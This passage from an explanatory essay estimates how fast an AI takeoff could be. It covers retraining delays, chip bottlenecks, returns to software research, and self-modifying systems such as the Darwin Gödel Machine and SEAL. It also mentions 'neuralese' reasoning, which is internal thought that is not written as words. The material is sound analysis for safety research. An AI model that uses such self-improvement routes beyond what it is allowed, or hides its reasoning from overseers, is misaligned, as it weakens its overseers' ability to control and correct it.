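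The sequence of steps therefore doesn't rule out a hard takeoff. A run as large as Grok 3's could in principle finish within a day, although it would need at least 240 times as many chips to finish in nine hours instead of 90 days. The estimates cover only pretraining. Reinforcement learning adds its own rounds, and a round can't end until the model has finished its tasks.

### Would retraining slow an explosion or stop it?

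Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, examines how training time would affect a software intelligence explosion. He first used a simple theory, guessing that once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before progress is twice as fast. The number depends on the returns to software research, and he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

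He then added retraining as a second step that follows the research. The whole cycle goes twice as fast only if both steps take half as long. Five doublings of software halve the research time. The company uses a sixth doubling to halve the training time, by training an equally capable model with half the computation instead of a more capable one with the same computation. Progress now takes six doublings instead of five to become twice as fast, so it still accelerates, but about 20% more slowly.

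The effect on the whole explosion is easy to calculate. If the pace doubles after every *N* doublings of software, each doubling takes 2^(−1/*N*) times as long as the one before, and all of them together take

*T*₁ / (1 − 2^(−1/*N*))

where *T*₁ is the length of the first. If the first doubling takes a month, the total is 7.7 months for *N* = 5 and 9.2 months for *N* = 6. Retraining matters more in an explosion that would otherwise be very fast. For *N* = 1 the total is two months, and with retraining *N* becomes 2 and the total rises to 3.4 months, an increase of 71%.

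In this theory, retraining can only delay an explosion, because adding one to *N* never makes a later doubling take longer than an earlier one. But the theory assumes that training time can keep halving. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't spread the work over enough chips at once. A more efficient algorithm may need fewer operations in each step but just as many steps. Once each step is as short as the hardware allows, further gains like this no longer shorten the training run.

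Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gives much longer delays. It starts on the day a company finishes training an AI that can do all AI research, after a run of 100 days and 10²⁹ operations. In the version without retraining, the company then uses all its chips for research, and every improvement takes effect at once. In the version with retraining, half the chips do research and the other half keep training the model with the latest methods. The AI's productivity rises in proportion to its total training, measured in operations at the original efficiency. This total grows slowly at first because the new training adds to the 100 days already completed. After 60 days, it is only 1.6 times its starting size.

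The table shows how long the AI's abilities take to become infinite in the model. In reality they would reach some limit earlier. As before, *N* is the number of software doublings after which progress is twice as fast.

| *N* | First software doubling, in months | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day first run | Months with retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
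| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | Not calculated |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With *N* = 3, the explosion takes 16 months instead of 5 if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely if training still takes 100 days when AI takes over the research, but much more plausible if training takes a month or less by then.

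The theory and the spreadsheet give different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the years before the explosion. In the theory, companies shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so a run that takes 100 days today takes only about ten by the time research is ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, research is about ten times as fast from the first day, but the most recent run still took 100 days. The theory is therefore a better fit if AI research is automated gradually, and the spreadsheet is a better fit if it is automated suddenly.

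Part of the difference probably comes from how the spreadsheet divides the chips. Davidson calculates that with half the chips, the first doubling of research would take about 60 days instead of 30. This could make the explosion last about twice as long even if training took no time. A company that could move chips freely between research and training might lose less.

The spreadsheet also favours a fast takeoff by assuming that the company can continue an existing run with better methods, so the earlier training keeps its value. If a new method required a new model with random weights, the company would have to replace that training before it had a better system. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil has built a version of the spreadsheet model with this requirement. The hypothetical 100-day run of 10²⁹ operations may be optimistic too, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula implies that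 a run of that size would need 200 days on 2024 hardware to avoid much waste.

Davidson's calculation of the delay, however, leaves out improvements that need no retraining. Better runtime efficiency lets a company run more copies of a finished model on the same chips, and post-training enhancements, such as better tools and prompts, can make the model more useful immediately. He says these might allow a very fast takeoff without training a new model from scratch.

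None of the cases in the table is a hard takeoff. Even the fastest, with no retraining, takes about 40 days. This isn't strong evidence, because the values of *N* and the first doubling time are guesses, and an AI would be far beyond human level some time before the model reaches infinity. But someone who expects a takeoff in three days has to assume faster research than in any of these cases, as well as much shorter training.

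### When could generations shrink without limit?

Models like Davidson's treat growth as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped to produce the next. Toby Ord drops this assumption in his mathematical study of intelligence explosions, which Forethought published in August 2026. In his model, an AI has to complete the whole loop before its improvements help with further research.

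Suppose, for example, that an AI's ability, *A*, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year. If growth is continuous, *A* reaches infinity after one year. If the AI instead gains *A*² once a year, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extremely fast, but *A* stays finite.

Ord asks when ability can pass every finite level before some fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Let *T*ₙ be the time that generation *n* takes, and Δ*A*ₙ the ability it adds. A singularity occurs if and only if

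Σ *T*ₙ < ∞ and Σ Δ*A*ₙ = ∞

where both sums run over infinitely many generations. In words, the generation times have to shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, and the gains have to add up to more than any finite amount. The proof is short. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, ability never rises above that total plus its starting value. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date and carry ability past every level.

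A singularity requires the times taken by successive generations to add up to a finite total, however much each generation adds. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. The condition fails, for example, if generation *n* takes 1/*n* of the time of the first, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

Suppose each generation doubles capability and the first takes 100 days. How much capability grows in a year then depends on how quickly that time shrinks for later generations.

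| Length of each generation | Generations completed in a year | Capability after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 days | 3 | 8 times the start |
| Half the previous one, but at least 10 days | 21 | About 2 million times |
| 100/*n* days for generation *n* | 21 | About 2 million times |
| Half the previous one for ever | Infinitely many by day 200 | No limit |

If each generation takes at least ten days, the first four take 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 days, or 187.5 days in total. Another 17 generations of ten days each fit into the rest of the year. Without that minimum, the times would keep halving, and the total would never exceed 200 days, however many generations there were.

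Only the last row meets the Zeno condition. Because Ord expects generation times to reach a floor, he describes a plausible explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at its usual rate.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. Generations get shorter and the growth rate rises.
3. Generation time reaches its floor. If each generation still improves the system by the same factor, capability again grows exponentially, but much faster than before.
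4. The possible improvements begin to run out, and growth slows until capability levels off.

In the example with a ten-day floor, the second phase lasts 187.5 days, and capability then doubles every ten days. The fourth phase could begin early or late. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips or neural networks and the lack of training data in some fields.

He also warns that *A* may not measure what people care about. For example, an AI's efficiency might become unlimited while it still does badly at work that nobody can reliably grade. Another possible measure is the average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task. A singularity in that measure would show only that the system is perfectly reliable at those tasks.

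### How much could a single run change?

Ord's theorem is about infinity, while a hard takeoff only has to go from human level to far beyond it. Meeting his conditions doesn't make a takeoff fast. If generation *n* takes 100/*n*^1.01 days, the times have a finite sum, so a singularity is possible, but only after about 27 years. In the third row of the table, a singularity is impossible, yet capability doubles 21 times in the first year.

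Ord points out that an explosion could be dangerous without unusual mathematics. If AI made research just ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. This would still be far from a hard takeoff, since three days would bring only a month of such progress.

A minimum generation time is a better argument against a hard takeoff than the absence of a singularity. If no generation takes less than ten days, at most one new generation can appear in any three-day period. A hard takeoff would then require a single generation to go most of the way from human level to far beyond it.

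Training has already been short enough in a narrow field. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within a few hours of a single training run. But Epoch AI estimates that AlphaZero's training took 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about three million times fewer than Grok 3's. DeepMind had far more computing power than the task required, so the program passed through the whole range of human skill almost at once. By contrast, companies training frontier language models choose runs large enough to keep their chips busy for months.

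Whether a general model could cross the range as quickly depends on how much more training it needs. Suppose a far superhuman model needs ten times as much training as a human-level one, the number of chips stays the same, and every day of the run counts equally. If the model reaches human level on day 9, it becomes far superhuman on day 90, 81 days later. To cross the range in three days, it would have to reach human level within the first eight hours. If it instead reaches human level on day 87 of a 90-day run, the last three days would have to make it far superhuman while adding only about 3% to its training.

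Past generations of models suggest that 3% isn't enough. GPT-4's training took 68 times as many operations as GPT-3's, and Grok 3's took 17 times as many as GPT-4's. Nobody knows how much training separates human-level from far superhuman AI, and particular skills may improve suddenly. Still, a large general gain in the last 3% of a run would depart from how models have improved so far.

A large improvement in algorithms could change these figures. Suppose a human-level AI, trained in 90 days, invents a training method that needs only a thousandth as many operations for the same result. On the same chips, a new model would match its inventor after about two hours. After three days, it would have had the equivalent of 33 times the inventor's training (1,000 × 3/90). Training operations increased 68-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and achieving the equivalent of that increase in three days would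 require a method about 2,000 times as efficient as the old one.

At Anson Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, a thousandfold gain equals three years of recent progress. An AI would have to find that gain more or less at once, and the method would have to work on a full-sized model the first time. That seems unlikely, but it would take only one discovery, not a singularity or a long series of ever shorter generations. This assumes that a short run has few enough steps and that 33 times as much training is enough to take a model far beyond human level.

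A 90-day training run can look like a hard takeoff from outside the company. If the company releases only the finished model, the public may see AI go from below human level to far above it in a single day. But the company could save and test copies of the unfinished model every few days during the run, which would give it weeks to notice what it was building and stop.

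## Does a limited supply of chips stop progress from accelerating?

Discovering a training method a thousand times as efficient as today's would take experiments, which also run on chips. During a software intelligence explosion, an AI company's AI researchers would become faster and more numerous as their software improved. But new chip factories take years to build, so the researchers would have to test their ideas on roughly the chips the company already had.

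### How AI companies use their chips

Before the final training run that produces a released model, researchers test many possible improvements, often on smaller models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, including any training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, give similar ratios.

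Companies also need chips to run the AI systems that help with research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, but the size of that share is not public.

Today's chips could run millions of AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model writes about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's models. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people and the chips for experiments stayed the same, each AI researcher would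 have a ten-thousandth of the computing power for experiments that each person had.

### When does progress accelerate on fixed chips?

Many forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe economic growth. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much a company can achieve with a given amount of computation, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

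d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ captures the loss from working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.6, they make progress only 1.5 times as fast because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by about a quarter.

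Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on both chips and software. In his study of intelligence explosions, Ord writes this as *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the amount of computing power, because doubling either quantity lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the first equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

The pace of progress is the percentage growth of *A*, which we get by dividing both sides by *A*:

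pace = δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

With *C* fixed, progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, progress continues at a constant exponential rate. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though every researcher is an AI that keeps getting more efficient.

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the pace by 2^(λ−β), so the pace doubles after 1/(λ−β) doublings of *A*. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the pace doubles after five doublings of software, the figure Davidson guessed in his work on retraining. Each doubling of software then takes 87% as long as the one before.

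In this model, a shortage of chips can only delay an explosion. Halving *C* when λ is 0.6 makes every doubling take about 1.5 times as long, but each is still shorter than the last by the same percentage as before. A shortage could stop an explosion only if it limited progress in some way that the equation leaves out. Experiments might become the bottleneck, or new methods might work only in ever larger training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a recent model of AI replacing human researchers, leaves both possibilities to future research.

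Authors usually combine λ and β into a single number, *r*, but they define it differently. Here *r* = λ/β, the returns to software research, as in Chan and colleagues. Ord uses *r* for 1+λ−β. Both versions have to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, but they give different values. In the example where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's *r* is 1.2. A high λ/β doesn't guarantee a fast explosion. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, λ/β is 3, but software still has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles.

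### How large are the returns to software research?

Researchers can estimate *r* from past growth. If the pace has been steady, the growing number of researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging gives

*r* = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *L*

If research effort doubles every year and software efficiency quadruples, *r* is 2.

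*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) made this comparison using several measures of software efficiency. One study found that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running language models halved about every 3.6 months, although part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimated that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts *r* above 1. But efficiency in image recognition took 15 or 16 months to double, and nearly half of all classes of computer algorithms had barely improved in decades.

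Other estimates leave more doubt. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed the estimation methods in 2024. They found it possible that the returns are high enough for an explosion, but the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields, according to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Chan and colleagues report more recent estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adjusts the evidence to account for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter, and gives a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

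The estimate of *r* depends heavily on how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. The table keeps their figure for inputs and varies the growth in efficiency across the estimates they list.

| Growth in efficiency per year | What it measures | *r* if inputs triple each year |
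|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, from an older study | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All software progress | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All software progress, Ho's best guess | 2.1 |

The estimates also depend on how researchers measure effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Most estimates ignore gains from post-training and better tools, so the true *r* could be higher.

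A more serious problem is that the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew at the same time. Ho and Whitfill's estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas Ord takes λ to be at most 1. One possible explanation is that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from more chips. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, β is 0.72 and the pace doubles after 3.6 doublings of software instead of 2.6. If λ is 1 but β stays at 1.01, progress doesn't accelerate.

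### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Researchers with few chips can think longer about which experiment to run, design it more carefully, or get more out of old results. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If *K* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is labour, a standard formula for effective research effort is

*R* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1−γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

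where γ is the weight of experiments. At σ = 1 the formula becomes *R* = *K*^γ *L*^(1−γ). The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and the chips for experiments stay the same, with γ set to one half.

| σ | Labour 100 times as large | Labour 10,000 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Effort 1.98 times as large | Effort 2.00 times as large |
| 1 | Effort 10 times as large | Effort 100 times as large |
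| 2 | Effort 30 times as large | Effort 2,550 times as large |

If σ is below 1, thinking and experiments are complements, which limits what extra thinking can achieve. Progress can then accelerate without end only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough for an explosion. If σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, as before.

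If σ is exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, λ has to be multiplied by labour's share of research, 1−γ. With a share of one half, λ would have to be more than twice β for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research is also a third, an *r* of 2.1 for all inputs together falls to 0.7 when only labour grows, which is below the threshold of 1 for acceleration.

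A σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but σ would have to be well below 1 to rule out a large burst of progress. At σ = 0.9, with equal weights, unlimited thinking could still make research effort up to 512 times as large.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips will buy much more computing power per employee. In their first specification, which counts the total computing power for research, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). In the second, which counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run a company could run, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking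 can't replace experiments at all.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can lead to opposite conclusions about how easily chips and researchers replace each other. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing power halves, and a company buys four times as much of it per researcher. The company seems to substitute chips for people readily, and the estimate of σ is 2. But suppose frontier training runs have also become eight times as large. One full-sized experiment now costs four times as much, and the company can run half as many per researcher. Since a fourfold rise in price has only halved the number of experiments per researcher, the company seems to find experiments hard to replace, and the estimate of σ is 0.5.

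Neither result is reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and many of the wages are rough estimates. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year implies nine times as much. Using the wrong ratio would change their estimates of σ only if the true ratio varied. The second specification is especially vulnerable to such variation because it effectively assumes that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed. In the first specification, σ fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

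AI companies could get much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Improvements that only work at larger scale

Chips could also limit progress if better methods pay off only in larger training runs. An earlier study estimated that software improvements made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of these gains by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more computation training then needed. Together, the improvements they tested increased efficiency by less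 than a factor of 10. They estimated that improvements they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10.

They attributed most of the missing gains to the Transformer replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. In their small experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

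The other large gain came from a better balance between model size and training data. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan had persuaded developers to use too little data as they scaled up. The Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022, and the correction made more difference in larger training runs. Together, the two large gains account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If companies had stopped increasing their computing power in 2012, they would have gained much less from the same discoveries.

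The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so estimates for frontier training depend on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also left better data out of their total because they considered the estimates of its effect too uncertain, but in the experiment on Patel's website, better data helped small models a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, compared with the 1.5-fold a year that they cite from Gundlach and colleagues for small models, although researchers may have tuned some of their methods specifically to match GPT-2.

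Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how scale-dependent gains could stop an explosion. Suppose capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. Raising *A* further has no effect until the company gets more chips.

In his Forethought article on data, Davidson considers the possibility that progress would be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve *r*, the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort, and he thinks it "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving *r* would reduce Davidson and Houlden's median to 0.6 and Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate to 0.95, both below 1. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Gundlach's team suggest an even larger reduction, since 1.5-fold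 growth at small scale is only 44% as fast as 2.5-fold growth at the frontier (ln 1.5 / ln 2.5).

But in a software intelligence explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed at a much larger scale than in these experiments. A company could immediately use any improvement that helps at the scale it has already reached, and its AI researchers might find many that people had missed. Only improvements that need still larger training runs would be unavailable. We don't know how many useful improvements are of each kind, so Davidson's halving is a reasonable warning but not an estimate.

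### Getting more out of each experiment

People who expect an explosion reply that researchers don't need to test every idea at full scale. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have also reduced the computation experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, researchers can repeat an old experiment with half the computation. But this gain disappears if they learn something useful only from experiments as advanced as the best current model, because they then have to make each experiment more ambitious as the model improves.

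Smaller experiments let researchers do more with the same chips. If researchers can learn what they need from a model that uses a thousandth of the frontier's computation, they can run 1,000 experiments with the computation that one frontier experiment would use. But Whitfill and Wu note that a constant saving like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It would make progress faster at every stage but wouldn't make it accelerate.

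For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. In the worst case, where thinking can't replace experiments at all, progress depends only on how many experiments the company can run. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, that number would have to grow more than 2^(0.4/0.6), or about 1.6, times with each doubling of software efficiency. After ten doublings, the experiments would have to be about 100 times smaller relative to the frontier. Experiments that began at a thousandth of the size of a frontier run would have to shrink to a hundred-thousandth and still be just as informative.

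Researchers can sometimes discover on a few chips that a method will work better on many. Gundlach and colleagues used tiny models but could still see the Transformer's advantage grow with scale, and their extrapolated factor of 77 is close to the 60 that an earlier study had estimated. But small experiments can also mislead. Later work traced the mistake in Kaplan's study partly to the small size of its models, and developers who followed the study's advice would have wasted computation until larger experiments corrected it.

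Researchers could also choose their experiments better. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. If one idea in 20 works, a perfect judge would need only a twentieth as many experiments to find the same number of good ideas. But a company could make this gain only once, because judgement that is already perfect can't reduce the number of experiments further unless it also leads to better ideas.

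Some improvements need hardly any experiments, for example rewriting code so that it uses the chips more efficiently. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the code currently achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, rewriting it can at most double its efficiency. AI researchers might make very fast progress on such work for a while and then run out of improvements to make.

### How fast could progress get?

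If these methods work well enough, *r* could stay above 1 even with a fixed supply of chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with Ho and Whitfill's averages, the first doubling of software would take 4.5 months, as it does today, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

Progress might start out much faster than today, because full automation would suddenly add many researchers. Davidson and Houlden expect an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Combining their figures with the calculation by Chan and colleagues gives the following times, which exclude any delay for training new models.

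| Initial speed-up | First doubling | First ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | All doublings, without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | 18 months | 19 months |
| 8 times | 17 days | 67 days | 72 days |
| 32 times | 4 days | 17 days | 18 days |

Davidson and Houlden's own simulations give less extreme results because they allow for a lower *r* and for limits on how good software can become. They give about a 60% chance that software progress alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Davidson and Houlden don't expect progress to average 30 times today's pace over a year without a major change in how AI works. They stress that much of this is guesswork, but even at 30 times today's pace, three days would bring only three months of progress.

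If the takeoff begins when AI can do all AI research, none of the cases in the table is a hard takeoff. A larger gap between λ and β wouldn't change that, because the first doubling alone takes more than three days. The initial speed-up would have to be about 46 for one doubling to fit into three days. If AI reaches human level in most other work much later, the result is different. With an initial speed-up of 8, all the doublings after the twelfth together take less than three days, although by then software would already be about 4,000 times as efficient as when the explosion began.

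## Could a self-improving system skip its education?

The estimates of how fast software could improve on a fixed stock of chips leave out the time needed to train new models. A system could improve that fast only if it became more capable without another round of training, which the no-shortcut premise rules out. It could try to improve without retraining by copying itself, thinking for longer, rewriting the software around its model, changing its existing weights, or inventing a better way to learn.

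### Copying and thinking for longer

A finished model is a file of a few terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy two terabytes in under three minutes, and the copy has everything the original learned in months of training. Extra copies add no knowledge, though they allow more attempts at a problem. If a model solves a certain problem once in 100 attempts, 100 copies trying once each have a 63% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming they fail independently. But if the problem requires a concept that the model lacks, every copy lacks it too.

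A company with enough chips could therefore have millions of AI workers within hours of finishing a human-level model. That might be the most abrupt change of the takeoff, but it can happen only once. After the copies fill the chips, further growth depends on reducing the computing power each copy needs. In his study for Forethought, Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion", because the amount of labour grows while the workers' intelligence stays the same. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making the systems smarter.

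The company can also run each copy faster or let it think for longer. At 100 times human speed, a system fits 300 days of thought into three days. Extra thinking can help a lot. Searching through possible moves raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating by more than 2,000 points with the same weights, which corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to one in its favour against the version without search. But AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, while a system thinking about a disease has to guess what each treatment would do. Such a system also loses its conclusions unless it saves them as notes or trains on them.

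### Rewriting the software around the model

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build anything like it until powerful language models arrived. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system consists of coding agents, each made up of a language model and a scaffold. The model's weights never change. The search starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

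1. The program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The program gives the resulting agent ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Part of the gain on the sample probably came from picking the agent that happened to do best on those tasks. The agents' changes to themselves included more precise tools for editing files and a routine that makes several attempts and chooses the best.

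Progress soon tapered off when the researchers had the original agent write every modification, so it mattered that the agents doing the rewriting also improved. The improved scaffold also helped models it had not been developed for, though by very different amounts.

| Model | SWE-bench score with the original scaffold | With the improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
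| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The same scaffold added 10 points for o3-mini and about 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This suggests that a good scaffold mostly brings out abilities a model already has, and that some models have more to bring out than others.

Ord expects such gains to level off because the scaffold is only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at AI research. Zhang and colleagues also think the underlying model limits their system. One run took about two weeks, with two agents in development at a time, and each new agent took roughly eight hours. Faster chips would only make the system reach its limit sooner.

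Some other systems have fewer restrictions. People fixed the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing agents from the archive, but Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. These systems may find good scaffolds faster, but a better scaffold doesn't give the model knowledge of a subject such as chemistry.

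However, a scaffold could add knowledge through memory. A model with fixed weights can learn a job if the scaffold saves useful notes and shows it the right ones. In his article on data for Forethought, Davidson observes that models already need far fewer examples to learn within a conversation than in training, and he expects learning within a conversation to improve massively during a software intelligence explosion. He thinks that improvement would require "neuralese", in which the model builds up a list of internal "thoughts" instead of words. Such a system could skip retraining, but it would still need an education because it would have to find out how the job is done.

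### Training an existing model further

Developers can teach a model something new by continuing to train it, without starting again from random weights, and a model could do the same to itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to write their own study material, a method they call SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. A program trains the model on the passage and the notes, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text again. If the notes led to good answers, the model learns to write more notes like them.

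The table shows the percentage of questions that a model with seven billion weights answered correctly without seeing the passage.

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own notes, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own notes, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

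After practice, the model learned more from its own notes than from those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. It reached this point after two rounds, each using 50 passages with five sets of notes per passage. Each set took 30 to 45 seconds to test, so all 500 tests would take about four to six hours if run one after another. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

But people had written the passages, and the model could already understand them when given the text. SEAL only moved that information into the weights. It also needed questions with known answers for every passage, although Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it still has the text.

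In another experiment, a small model chose how to train itself on abstract puzzles. Its choices led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before practice. The researchers tested it on eight puzzles they knew it could solve with the right training, and a procedure designed by people solved all eight. The model was still learning to train itself as well as people could train it.

Repeated changes to the weights also cause forgetting. As SEAL learned one passage after another, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse, though they never collapsed completely. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each change and rejects it or scales it down if it would make the model forget too much. But even if each update erased only a ten-thousandth of the model's remaining earlier knowledge, just 37% would be left after 10,000 updates. The system could practise old material along with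 the new, but that takes time and chips.

Distillation passes abilities from one model to another. Ordinary training shows a model only the word that actually came next, while distillation shows it the probability that a teacher model gave to every possible word. The student adjusts its weights to reduce

−Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

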